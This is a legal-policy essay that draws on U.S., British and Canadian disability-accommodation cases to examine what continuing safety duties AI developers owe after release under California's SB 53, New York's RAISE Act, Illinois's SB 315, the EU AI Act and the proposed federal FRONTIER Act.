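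Werner said that an accommodation would fundamentally change its training programme, but it expressly said that it was not claiming any financial burden. In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Drivers Management, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that a jury did not need to hear the hardship defence, because Werner had offered no evidence of how the accommodation would affect "its business as a whole", which was carrying goods. The jury awarded Robinson $75,000 in compensation and $36 million in punitive damages, but a statutory cap reduced the punitive damages to $300,000.

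The phrase "business as a whole" is a little stricter than the statute, which also lists the effect on the particular facility. A company could probably still win by proving that an accommodation would wreck one important operation. Werner struggled because it had almost no evidence of harm at any level of its business.

Another deaf driver lost his case in *Buccieri v. Brewster Ambulance Service, Inc.* (2026), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. John Buccieri applied to drive vans that carry one wheelchair user at a time, usually to medical appointments. He proposed to communicate with dispatchers through a video service that connects deaf callers to a sign language interpreter. Under his plan, the company would provide a phone holder, and he would pull over to take calls.

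Brewster, which had about 1,800 employees, based its case on safety rather than the price of a phone holder. Distracted driving was the main cause of its accidents, and its drivers used a one-button radio to keep their eyes on the road. Passengers sometimes had heart attacks or strokes on the way, and the video service did not help Buccieri hear them. He argued on appeal that he could watch passengers in the mirror, but he had produced no evidence that this would work in the dark. The court held that no reasonable jury could find an accommodation that would let him do the essential parts of the job without undue hardship.

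This case is weaker authority on hardship than it first appears. The jury answered "yes" to whether the accommodation would cause undue hardship "and/or" pose a direct threat to safety, so its answer does not show which it accepted. The appeal court also conflated hardship with the separate question of whether Buccieri could do the job at all.

Still, the employers' records help explain why Brewster won and others lost. Brewster's managers discussed the communication problems in emails before they decided, and they gave Buccieri written reasons when they rejected him. Werner's vice president had no notes of the research she said she had done. Johns Hopkins also argued that a deaf nurse would endanger patients by missing alarms, but the judge dismissed this as an afterthought because the hospital had mentioned only cost when it withdrew the offer.

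An employer also needs evidence for its cost estimate. In 2022 PepsiCo hired Clifford Rau, who is blind, for a call centre in North Carolina, then decided that it could not accommodate him. The company had tested two screen readers and found that three of the twelve programs in its software would not work with them. It told Rau that a rebuild would take at least a year and cost $500,000 to $1 million. The EEOC alleged in its complaint, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. PepsiCo Beverage Sales, LLC* (2024), that this estimate was speculation and not based on hard data. It put PepsiCo's operating budget at about $75 billion, so even $1 million would be only 0.0013% of it. PepsiCo had also turned down a state agency's offer to assess its systems and provide the equipment at no charge.

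PepsiCo settled in April 2026, agreeing to pay $270,000 and to work with an expert on making the software accessible (EEOC, 2026). No court ruled on the estimate, so the case shows what the agency will challenge but doesn't establish what the law requires. *If Free Help Was Available and You Turned It Down* (2026), written by an employment lawyer for The Employer Handbook, advises companies to document both the figure and how they reached it.

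PepsiCo had one argument that a court might have taken seriously. It planned to replace the software in 2025 with a version that would work with screen readers, so a rebuild finished in mid-2023 would have been useful for only about two years. That lowers the benefit in the first-stage comparison of cost and benefit. AI developers could make the same argument very often, because they replace their models every few months. The Employer Handbook answers that a planned upgrade does not suspend the duty, and the employer still has to look for an interim solution. That seems right for AI as well, since a model can do a lot of damage in the six months before it is replaced.

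British tribunals can accept less evidence. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Aleem v E-Act Academy Trust Limited* (2021), a science teacher had moved to a lower-paid supervising role because of her mental health. The school trust kept paying her a teacher's salary for about nine months, and she argued that it should do so indefinitely. A witness for the trust said it faced "financial pressures". The teacher later tried to challenge this with the trust's published accounts, but the original tribunal refused to reopen the case. The Appeal Tribunal held that the original tribunal could rely on the witness and consider the large cost of paying her a teacher's salary until she retired.

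The American approach looks safer to apply to AI developers. Usually only the developer knows what its safeguards cost, so a tribunal that accepted a general statement about financial pressure could not check it.

### The same words at different heights

The meaning of "undue hardship" varies by statute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also requires American employers to accommodate workers' religious practices unless this would cause undue hardship. For decades, lower courts read a 1977 Supreme Court decision, *Hardison*, as allowing an employer to refuse any accommodation that would cost more than a trivial ("de minimis") amount. The EEOC warned employers in its disability guidance that the ADA's standard was different.

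In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court raised the standard an employer must meet to refuse a religious accommodation. Gerald Groff, a postal worker, refused to work on Sundays because of his faith. A lower court had found that the burden on his colleagues, the disruption to work and the damage to morale were enough hardship to excuse his employer. The Supreme Court held that an employer must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". The American Bar Association notes that the Court did not decide whether the Postal Service had to accommodate Groff.

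The new test has made a difference. *BART loses $7.8 million appeal over religious vaccine accommodation denials* (Santiago, 2026) describes a case against San Francisco's regional rail operator, which had required its staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The operator found 70 workers eligible for a possible religious accommodation but decided that it could not accommodate any of them. Six sued and won a total of $7.8 million, and in September 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the award. The operator had to show that the alternatives were substantially less safe, not just that vaccination was the most effective precaution. It had not put the public health guidance it relied on into evidence.

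In this case, as in Brewster's and Werner's, the employer used safety as a reason to refuse. An AI developer usually couldn't do that, because the step would be meant to protect people. It would have to rely on expense, delay or the loss of useful features. Occasionally it might have a safety argument, for example if a filter stopped security researchers from finding and fixing weaknesses.

Canada sets the limit higher. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Meiorin* decision (1999) concerned Tawney Meiorin, a forest firefighter in British Columbia who had done the job well for three years. The province introduced a fitness test requiring her to run 2.5 kilometres in 11 minutes, and she lost her job because she was 49.4 seconds too slow. The case was about sex discrimination, but its legal test also applies to disability. An employer must show that its standard is reasonably necessary by proving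 that it is impossible to accommodate the worker without undue hardship. The province failed to show this, and Meiorin got her job back.

Some courts then took "impossible" too literally. In *Hydro-Québec* (2008), an employee with physical and mental health problems had missed 960 days of work in seven and a half years. The Quebec Court of Appeal thought the company had to prove that accommodating her was impossible. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employer only has to prove undue hardship. The employer must adjust the work if it can do so without undue hardship, but it does not have to change working conditions fundamentally or keep employing someone who will be unable to work for the foreseeable future.

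Ontario is even stricter on cost alone. Its Human Rights Commission treats a cost as undue only if it is so large that it would change the organisation's essential nature or substantially affect its viability. This guidance is not a statute, but it sets a far higher limit than the old reading of *Hardison*.

Suppose an AI developer spends $10 billion a year and refuses to install a monitoring system that would cost $40 million a year, or 0.4% of its spending (the figures are invented). Suppose the system's benefits are large enough to pass the first-stage test. The old *Hardison* standard would excuse the developer, since $40 million is not trivial. Under *Groff* it would have to show that the extra cost was substantial for a business of its kind, which would be difficult at 0.4%. The ADA's "significant difficulty or expense" test would probably give the same result, although *Searls* would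 not settle the matter because the developer's share is more than 50 times the hospital's. In Ontario the developer would have to pay unless the expense threatened its viability or changed what kind of organisation it was. A legislature that borrowed "undue hardship" for AI developers would therefore need to say which of these limits it meant.

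## What keeps the duty going after the first step?

An employer that cannot prove undue hardship has to make the accommodation, and may later have to make another. Carolyn Humphrey typed up doctors' dictation for Memorial Hospitals Association in California. Her work was excellent, but obsessive compulsive disorder made it hard for her to leave the house. Washing and preparing her hair could take three hours, and on some days she was still getting ready at five or six in the evening. In June 1995, after a psychiatrist diagnosed the disorder, the hospital agreed that she could start at any hour on the days she was scheduled to work.

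She still had six unreported absences in August and six in September. She emailed to ask whether she could type at home, as some of her colleagues did. The hospital refused because she had disciplinary warnings for lateness and absence. It reminded her that she already had flexible hours and suggested nothing else. In October, after two more absences, it fired her.

In *Humphrey v. Memorial Hospitals Association*, Judge Stephen Reinhardt (2001) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the duty to accommodate is "continuing" and "not exhausted by one effort". An employer must consider another accommodation if the employee asks for one, or if it knows that the first is failing and that the employee needs something more. Humphrey's psychiatrist had warned the hospital that she might have to take time off, and the hospital conceded that it would have granted leave if she had asked before her dismissal.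 The court held that the hospital should have explored other options without waiting for her to name the right one. She was still entitled to seek a bigger change after the flexible hours she chose in June failed. The court did not decide whether she met the legal definition of a qualified disabled worker, which she still had to establish to win her case.

Reinhardt also gave a practical reason for the rule. If employees got only one accommodation, they would have an incentive to ask for the most drastic one in case a smaller one failed. A regulator that could act only on the day an AI model was released would have a similar incentive to demand the heaviest safeguards whenever it was unsure. If it can require more later, it can accept lighter safeguards first, which is also better for the developer. But this works only when the harm from a failed first attempt is tolerable. Humphrey's employer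 lost some typing, but if a safeguard against biological weapons failed, there might be no chance to try again.

The duty has limits. An employee can't keep putting off dismissal by asking for leave every time she is about to lose her job, and if one period of leave has failed, a court may count that against a request for another.

### Doing something is not always enough

Sean Raymond worked for a union benefits fund in New York for nearly 30 years. In his last job, he drove to hospitals and nursing homes to explain the benefits to staff. He had a vein condition that caused dangerous blood clots, and his doctor told him to avoid driving for long periods. In January 2018 the fund moved him to an area covering most of Long Island, then gave the four facilities furthest from his home to a colleague.

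He managed for six months before his condition worsened and he went into hospital. His doctor advised him not to sit or drive for more than thirty minutes at a time. By the fund's own account, at least nine of his remaining facilities were further away than that. He asked for his old area back, but the fund refused. It later insisted that he could return only if he had no medical restrictions, and dismissed him in February 2019.

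The trial judge treated any helpful response as sufficient, and thought that removing the four stops was an accommodation that defeated the claim. In July 2026 the Second Circuit disagreed. Judge Robert Sack explained in *Raymond v. 1199SEIU National Benefit Fund* (2026) that a reduced workload counts only if it is effective, meaning that it addresses the worker's physical limits and lets him do the essential parts of the job.

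Raymond has not won yet. The court sent the claim back because the evidence left several questions open, including how limited he was and whether he could pull over on the way to stretch his legs. The ruling also leaves in place a jury verdict for the fund on his separate claim that it dismissed him because of his disability.

An AI developer that blocked four known attacks and left nine others working would also have done something useful without solving the problem. But "effective" is easier to define for Raymond, who either can or cannot do his rounds. Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so a duty for developers would need a standard for how much reduction is enough.

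### When circumstances change

Raymond's case also shows how an accommodation can stop working because the person's health gets worse. The EEOC calls the duty "ongoing" for this reason. For example, a worker with diabetes may develop an eye condition and ask for a device that enlarges text on a screen. The employer can ask for evidence that diabetes caused the eye condition, but the worker does not have to prove that the condition is itself a disability.

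Changes can also help the employer. An employer that grants leave to someone who can't give a return date may ask for regular updates and reconsider whether keeping the job open has become an undue hardship.

An employer may even withdraw an accommodation that works. David Bourke, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Illinois, needed a cane to walk even short distances. The hospital reserved him a parking space near the room where he kept his mobility scooter overnight. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, the hospital closed the entrance he used and screened all staff at other doors. It offered him a space by another building, with an unlocked place for the scooter out of public view. Bourke feared that someone would steal the scooter, so he refused and walked instead, which he said made his hip pain worse.

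In *Bourke v. Collins* (July 2025, available from FindLaw), the Seventh Circuit ruled for the hospital. The court refused to adopt Bourke's proposed rule that an employer must prove undue hardship whenever it alters an accommodation. An employer may choose among reasonable accommodations, so it may replace one with another when circumstances change. The court added that the hospital would have passed a hardship test anyway, because the old arrangement let Bourke travel through the building before anyone had screened him.

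The court distinguished an earlier case in which American Airlines had let an employee with multiple sclerosis work from home in Chicago, then told her to work in Texas, which left her with no accommodation. Unless something has changed, an employer cannot withdraw an accommodation just because it is inconvenient or burdensome. By this reasoning, an AI developer could replace one working safeguard with another fairly freely, but could not remove a safeguard just because customers found it annoying.

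Many employers now want to withdraw permission to work from home. Burr & Forman's *New Telework Accommodation Guide* reports that in February 2026 the EEOC and the federal government's personnel office published answers to questions about this for federal agencies. According to the National Law Review's summary, an employer may re-evaluate an individual's arrangement and change or end it, depending on whether an effective alternative is available in the office. The law firm Littler lists changes in job requirements, operational needs and the law among the grounds for re-evaluation, and notes that the EEOC warns against withdrawing accommodations wholesale. The employer still has to consider each person's case on the evidence.

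### A better option

Suppose a clerk with poor sight uses a magnifier that lets her do her job, and somebody then invents software that would make the job much easier. An American employer can probably refuse to buy it. Under the procedure Sack set out, a court first asks whether the existing accommodation is effective, and if it is, "the inquiry stops there". The accommodation doesn't have to be perfect, or the one the worker would most like. The employer must consider a new request but doesn't necessarily have to grant it.

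If the magnifier stops being good enough, perhaps because the clerk's sight deteriorates, the employer must reconsider the accommodation, and the software becomes a serious option. So in American employment law, a better option mainly matters once the current one no longer works.

This would be a poor rule to copy for AI, because it would let a developer keep a tolerable filter for years while much better ones became available at the same price. British law on service providers is more helpful. Under its statutory code, as Lawson and Orchard summarise it in *The Anticipatory Reasonable Adjustment Duty*, the duty is "continuing" and "evolving", and providers should regularly review how they are meeting it. A step that was once reasonable may no longer be sufficient. Because cost is one of the code's factors, a provider may also have to take a step it once reasonably refused if the price has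 fallen.

### What the duty holder has to know

The ADA requires employers to accommodate "known" limitations. The worker usually has to tell the employer about the limitation, but doesn't have to use legal language or put anything in writing. A relative or a doctor can make the request instead. In an EEOC example, a new employee says enough by telling her employer that her wheelchair won't fit under her desk. Asking for a new chair because the old one is uncomfortable isn't enough, because the employee hasn't connected the request to a medical condition.

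Sometimes the employer has to raise the subject of accommodation itself. The EEOC thinks an employer should do so if it knows about the disability, and knows or has reason to know that the disability is causing problems at work and prevents the person from asking for help. Its example is a messenger with an intellectual disability who keeps confusing letters for "R. Miller" and "T. Miller". The employer suspects the reason and realises that he can't ask for help, so it should ask him whether writing out the first names would be better.

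Lawyers distinguish between what someone knew (actual knowledge) and what they should have known (constructive knowledge). Either is enough to trigger a British employer's duty. The difference could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer whose duty covered only the problems it actually knew about could limit that duty by not monitoring how people used its model. Including constructive knowledge would remove much of that advantage, although somebody would have to decide how hard the developer should have looked for problems.

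### The interactive process

Once an American employer knows that a worker needs an accommodation, the two should work out together what would help, in what lawyers call the interactive process. In *Humphrey*, Reinhardt described it as mandatory for the employer and said that both sides must communicate and explore the options in good faith, without delaying or obstructing the process.

The worker therefore has obligations too. She has to describe the problem, though she doesn't need to know the solution. If the disability or the need for a change is not obvious, the EEOC allows the employer to ask for reasonable medical documentation, and a worker who refuses to supply it loses her entitlement to the accommodation. But the employer usually can't demand her complete medical records, because most of their contents will be unrelated to the request.

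A worker can also lose by turning down a suitable offer of accommodation. Memorial Hospitals asked the Supreme Court to hear Humphrey's case, arguing that she had known about leave and rejected it. In *Memorial Hospitals Association v. Humphrey*, a brief for the U.S. government, Olson, Boyd and colleagues advised the Court not to take the case. They accepted that an employer should not be liable for failing to provide something the worker had categorically refused. But they argued that Humphrey had at most preferred to try flexible hours first, and that nobody had told her the alternative to leave was no accommodation. They also read the ADA as making the employer mainly responsible for finding a solution once the worker has disclosed her limitations.

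The appeal courts appear to disagree about whether an employer breaks the law just by failing to discuss accommodations with an employee. The Ninth Circuit held that Memorial Hospitals had broken the law by refusing to discuss alternatives. In *Bourke*, the Seventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that a hospital had withdrawn an employee's parking space without consulting him and had caused the process to break down. It held that this was not enough for liability, because courts in that circuit look at the resulting accommodation.

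The difference between them is smaller than it sounds. Even in *Humphrey*, the employer was liable only if a reasonable accommodation would have been possible. Bourke's employer had offered one that worked, while Humphrey's offered nothing after the flexible hours failed. The process matters most when a solution exists that nobody has mentioned, because an employer that refuses to talk may then be liable for not finding it. That would be a useful rule for AI developers, who will often be the only people able to identify a fix for a problem that an outsider reports.

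### Planning for people who have not arrived yet

These American cases each involve one worker and one employer, whereas Britain's anticipatory duty protects people a service provider or public authority has not yet met.

Lawson and Orchard trace the duty to the wording of the Disability Discrimination Act 1995, which referred to "a disabled person" in its rules on employment but to "disabled persons" in its rules on services. The government's disability advisers concluded from the plural that service providers owed the duty to disabled people generally, before any particular customer was at a disadvantage. The official codes of practice called this duty anticipatory, and the Court of Appeal endorsed the idea in *Roads v Central Trains* (2004).

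In *Asiimwe v Lambeth*, Mrs Justice Heather Williams (2026) recounts the case of Mr Roads, who used a wheelchair and could not cross the footbridge at Thetford station to reach the platform for trains to Norwich. The other route was a half-mile detour along a lane that was very difficult in a wheelchair. He wanted the train company to provide an accessible taxi. The company replied that he could take a train in the opposite direction, to Ely, and change platforms there.

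The Court of Appeal held that the taxi was a reasonable step. Lord Justice Sedley said that a company cannot anticipate every individual's needs, but it can consider which features obstruct people with particular kinds of disability. So a court should first ask whether the footbridge and the lane were a serious obstacle for wheelchair users as a class, and only then whether they had obstructed Mr Roads. Mr Roads did not need detailed statistics to prove the obstacle to the class. Sedley also said the aim was to bring access as close as reasonably possible to what the general public gets, so a long trip in the wrong direction was not good enough.

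*Finnigan v Northumbria Police* (2013) clarified what acting in advance involves. Police officers searched a profoundly deaf man's home three times and never brought a sign language interpreter. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge was wrong to ask how well the officers had communicated with him on each occasion. The force normally carried out searches in spoken English, so it had to adjust that practice for deaf people as a class. Leaving officers to improvise with each person could not satisfy the duty, even if they communicated well.

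But Finnigan lost his appeal. The trial judge had found that communication was effective during two of the searches and that Finnigan had deliberately refused to cooperate during the third, so the lack of planning had not harmed him. A claimant has to show both that the defendant failed to plan for the class and that this failure put the claimant at a disadvantage.

The duty never requires a provider to take a step that would fundamentally change the nature of its service, and courts allow some latitude in how the provider solves the problem. In a case about the government's televised COVID-19 briefings, the High Court held that broadcasting two of them without a sign language interpreter breached the duty. The court rejected the claimant's argument that the other briefings, where the BBC usually added an interpreter on screen, also needed one on the platform beside the speakers.

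### A good system that fails one person

In June 2026 the High Court decided whether a provider breaches the duty if it plans properly for a class but still lets somebody down. Patrick Asiimwe had a stroke in 2018 that left him with a brain injury, impaired memory and sight, and difficulty moving around. In October 2021 he applied to Lambeth, a London borough, for help as a homeless person. The council accepted that he needed a home in Lambeth or within 30 minutes by public transport of St Thomas' Hospital, where he was being treated.

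The council gave him nowhere to live for three months, then put him in a flat in North Finchley, which met neither condition. In November 2022 he asked the council to reassess whether the flat was suitable. It did so almost seven months later, after he had started legal proceedings, and found the flat unsuitable. It offered him a suitable home in Lambeth in September 2023, a week after a court gave him permission to take his case further. By then he had spent nearly 20 months in North Finchley.

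Lambeth was placing about 70% of people in his position outside the borough. The trial judge agreed that this put disabled people with carers at a substantial disadvantage, because their carers might not be able to reach them. But she thought the council had taken reasonable steps. It had a policy that gave such people priority for homes in the borough, a monitored transfer list for urgent cases, and procedures for reviews and complaints. With about 5,000 people in temporary accommodation, it could not reasonably check on every disabled person itself. She attributed Asiimwe's experience to "ad hoc" failures in a reasonable system and dismissed his claim.

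Asiimwe first argued on appeal that he should win even if the system was reasonable, because the council had not applied it to him. Williams rejected this on the wording of the Equality Act, in three steps:

1. For services and public functions, section 20 requires reasonable steps to avoid a disadvantage to disabled people as a class.
2. Under section 21(1), a provider breaches the duty by failing to take those steps.
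3. Under section 21(2), it discriminates against a disabled person if it fails to comply with "that duty" in relation to that person.

Asiimwe's lawyer relied on the last provision because it refers to a person in the singular. Williams replied that "that duty" still means the duty to the disadvantaged class, and that the singular only identifies who can sue, namely a member of that class. A provider that has taken the steps it owed to the class has not breached that duty, even if it then makes a mistake with one person.

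The lawyer objected that this would produce absurd results. Suppose a public building bans dogs except guide dogs, and one employee wrongly turns away a blind visitor. The lawyer thought the visitor must surely have a claim. Williams thought that he might, but not necessarily for a failure to make reasonable adjustments. If the employee acted out of prejudice, the refusal could be direct discrimination. The visitor might also have a claim for unfavourable treatment arising from his disability. And if managers had never told staff about the exception, the building's system was not reasonable in the first place. If the building had made no exception for guide dogs, the first blind visitor it turned away could sue.

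Asiimwe won on his other argument. The burden was on Lambeth to show that it had taken reasonable steps. Failures in one person's case can be evidence that the whole system does not work, but the trial judge had treated them as irrelevant to that question. Nobody had explained why the reassessment took so long, and the council had produced no evidence of how quickly it usually dealt with such requests. Williams sent the case back to the same judge to decide again on the evidence already given, without letting the council add to it. She did not decide that Lambeth had breached the duty.

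A provider with reasonable systems does not breach the anticipatory duty just by failing one person. This is a convincing reading of the statute, though a higher court could still take a different view. The provider should still expect to explain the failure, and this will probably matter more in practice, because a written policy is easy to produce and shows little about what happens to the people it covers.

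The explanation for a failure matters more than the failure itself. If a fairly good system failed one person in 200 (an invented rate), it would fail 25 of Lambeth's 5,000, and any of them might sue. Courts mostly hear from the people a system has failed, so a judge can't tell much about how good the system is from one such person. The judge needs to know why the failure happened and how many others there were.

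The numbers for AI would be larger. A filter that stopped all but one in 10,000 harmful requests would still let through 100 out of a million. On the *Lambeth* approach, none of those 100 would automatically breach the duty, but the developer would need records of how often its filter failed and why. This seems fair for ordinary misuse, since no filter is perfect. The approach is less reassuring where one missed request could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and a court might then find that a system with that failure rate was never reasonable.

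### An employee and a customer

The British duty to employees is reactive, unlike the anticipatory duty to customers, even when the same organisation owes both. Suppose a bank employs a deaf cashier. Its duty to her begins when it knows, or ought to know, that she is at a substantial disadvantage, and the steps depend on what would help her in her job. If the bank agrees to provide captions at staff meetings and then keeps forgetting, she probably has a claim, because it owes the duty to her as an individual. Williams expressly limited her ruling to services and public functions.

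The bank has to think about deaf customers before it has any. A deaf customer's claim would go to a court rather than to the tribunal that would hear the cashier's. The court would ask whether the bank had taken reasonable steps for deaf customers as a group and whether any failure had put the customer making the claim at a disadvantage. If the bank normally provides an interpreter on request and one branch forgets to book one, the customer may have no claim under this duty.

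The two duties can overlap once the bank gets to know a customer. Under the statutory code, which Williams quotes, it may become reasonable to take a particular step for someone who has pointed out a difficulty or suggested a solution. Similarly, an AI developer would have to plan at release for kinds of misuse without knowing who will attempt them, but once a researcher reports a way around its filter, it would have a specific problem to fix.

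## What do AI statutes require after a model is released?

California, New York and Illinois now have statutes aimed at the largest frontier developers. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the state later amended it to follow California's law closely. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. All three statutes require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but none sets a level of safety the plan must achieve.

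### The developer writes its own rules

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The core section, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which these state laws define roughly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

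The company has to describe its approach to ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies as a result, and its response to incidents. But the company picks both the thresholds and the mitigations. One developer could meet the requirement to describe its approach by promising constant monitoring as soon as a model can help a novice with virology, while another could meet it by promising only to update its terms of use.

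The words "comply with" make a voluntary promise legally binding, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose developer A's framework commits it to disabling a compromised feature within 24 hours, while developer B's commits it only to "considering appropriate measures". Attackers get past both companies' filters on the same day. If A takes 36 hours to disable the feature, it has broken the law. B has probably complied even if it considers measures and takes none.

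However, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly weaken a promise, though the section doesn't require the justification to be a good one. The company also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how well it follows its framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Journalists and customers can compare frameworks, and a very weak one would embarrass the company.

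Several of these duties continue after release. The company must keep following its framework and review it at least once a year. If it releases a substantially modified version of a model, it must publish a new transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessments. But the yearly review covers the framework, not the safeguards on each model. The section ties the review of mitigations to the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. If, six months after release, somebody finds a reliable way around an unchanged model's filter, whether the developer must fix the filter depends mostly on what it wrote in its own framework. An American employer has less freedom, because under *Humphrey* it must consider another accommodation once it knows the first is failing.

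The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's wording. Its engrossed text, an official version from before the governor signed the bill, uses the same revenue and compute thresholds and starts the framework duty on 1 January 2028. It also adds a yearly independent audit of whether the company met the statute's requirements, which include following the company's own framework, so a company that fully followed a weak framework could still get a clean report.

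New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to write, publish, follow and annually review their own framework. In August 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies these laws cover, asked California to strengthen SB 53. That weakens the argument that developers couldn't cope with stricter rules, though a large company may find them easier to bear than a smaller rival would.

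### Stronger duties that didn't survive

California's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

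The bill also listed four things that would help show whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of its safety protocol;
2. how faithfully it followed the protocol;
3. how the protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models;
4. how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks.

Under this list, a court could have found developer B's vague promise inadequate, so keeping it would not have been a sufficient defence. The third item resembles the comparison with other employers' spending that the Appeal Tribunal allowed in *Cordell*, and it has the same weakness if the whole industry does too little.

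At least some of SB 1047's duties would have continued after release. The developer would have had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year and keep the ability to shut down the copies of the model that it controlled. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. His veto is therefore little evidence of whether a duty of reasonable care would have worked.

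New York considered a similar duty in an earlier print of the RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, which would have required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The threshold for critical harm was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The bill also barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk, and required the developer's yearly review to account for changes in its models' capabilities and in industry best practice. New York dropped the ban when it amended the Act to follow California's approach.

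The ban might have continued to apply after a model's release, because the print defined "deploy" to include making a model available to others for use. A company that sells access to a model makes it available every day, so a model that was safe enough to deploy in March might have become unlawful to deploy by September. This argument is much weaker for a company that publishes a model's weights.

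### Europe's duty to mitigate

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already in force, imposes a general duty to reduce risk. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. These providers must test their models (including by attacking them), keep them secure, and report serious incidents. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use.

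The duty continues after release because it covers risks from use. According to the recitals, which explain the Act's purposes, providers should keep assessing and mitigating risks throughout the model's life and monitor it once it is on the market. But Article 55 doesn't specify how far a provider must reduce the risk.

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice sets out a method for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. A provider can sign the code to help show that it complies with Article 55, and one that doesn't sign has to show this another way. A signatory writes down in advance what level of risk it will accept, mostly in terms of what the model can do, and leaves a safety margin. It goes ahead only if the risk meets those criteria. If the risk later becomes unacceptable, the signatory has to add mitigations or, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

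Signatories also have to look for problems after release, for example by collecting user feedback and giving independent evaluators access to the model. They reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think one has become inadequate. For their most capable models, they generally send the Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. These updates are in addition to any reassessment that a particular event triggers.

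A European developer must therefore meet a definite level of mitigation, though it proposes that level itself. The main difference from California is that the regulator can dispute the level. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, and the Commission can demand mitigations if its own evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Developer B's promise to consider appropriate measures would probably be judged inadequate on first reading, because it contains no criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

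Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, did not change these dates. It postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

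### A federal definition of "acceptable"

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. The comparison covers both the probability and the size of the benefits and risks.

The bill divides developers by size. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have duties much like those in SB 53, plus a yearly audit. The benefit test matters mainly for a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Such a company would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed assessor, to check continually whether its safeguards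 reached the acceptable level and to report at least every six months.

This is the closest of the American texts to a continuing duty. Suppose that two months after a favourable report, someone publishes a technique that defeats a model's main filter against weapons questions. Under the bill, the process would run as follows:

1. If the assessor decides that its favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Commerce Department.
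2. The developer has seven days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the assessor's recommendations.
3. The assessor has another seven days to give an opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. The developer sends its response and the opinion to the department no later than 21 days after it received the report.

New capabilities, a material change to the model, or new information about an unchanged model is enough to start this process. Because the assessor's conclusion triggers it, a developer would gain less by staying ignorant of how people misuse its model. If the assessor thinks a failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

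However, the bill never plainly requires a developer to reach the acceptable level. A very large developer must hire an assessor, give it access, and respond to its recommendations, or face penalties. But the response need only describe the action the developer "has taken or intends to take". A company that replied that it intended to do very little would get a bad opinion from the assessor and have to summarise it for the department, but it may not have broken any express duty to mitigate. The drafters seem to have foreseen this, because an assessor whose client's models fall short can keep its licence if it recommended adequate fixes and the developer failed to carry them out.

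The government might close the gap in two ways. The bill requires the department to write regulations about "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could turn some recommendations into orders, although the phrase appears among the rules for assessors. The Secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would normally lapse within 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it. A developer with inadequate safeguards could probably continue as before if no catastrophe was imminent.

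An emergency order would also do little about published weights. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Someone who downloaded the model last year and runs it alone doesn't obviously fall into any of these groups.

### Total benefits and the next safeguard

The bill compares all of a model's benefits with all of its remaining catastrophic risk, whereas Posner and Calabresi weighed the cost of a single accommodation against its benefit.

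Let V be the model's anticipated benefits and R the catastrophic risk that remains with its present safeguards, with both measured in expected dollars. The bill treats the mitigation as acceptable if

V > R.

Now suppose that a further safeguard would cost C and reduce the risk by r. Under a test like Posner's, the developer has to adopt it if

C ≤ k × r,

where k is again a number somewhat above 1.

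Suppose a model provides benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a $2 trillion disaster (the figures are invented). R is then $2 billion. A monitoring system costing $40 million a year would halve the risk, so r is $1 billion. The model passes the bill's test without the system, because its benefits are 25 times R, so the developer could leave the system out. Under the second test, the developer would have to install it, because r is 25 times the system's cost.

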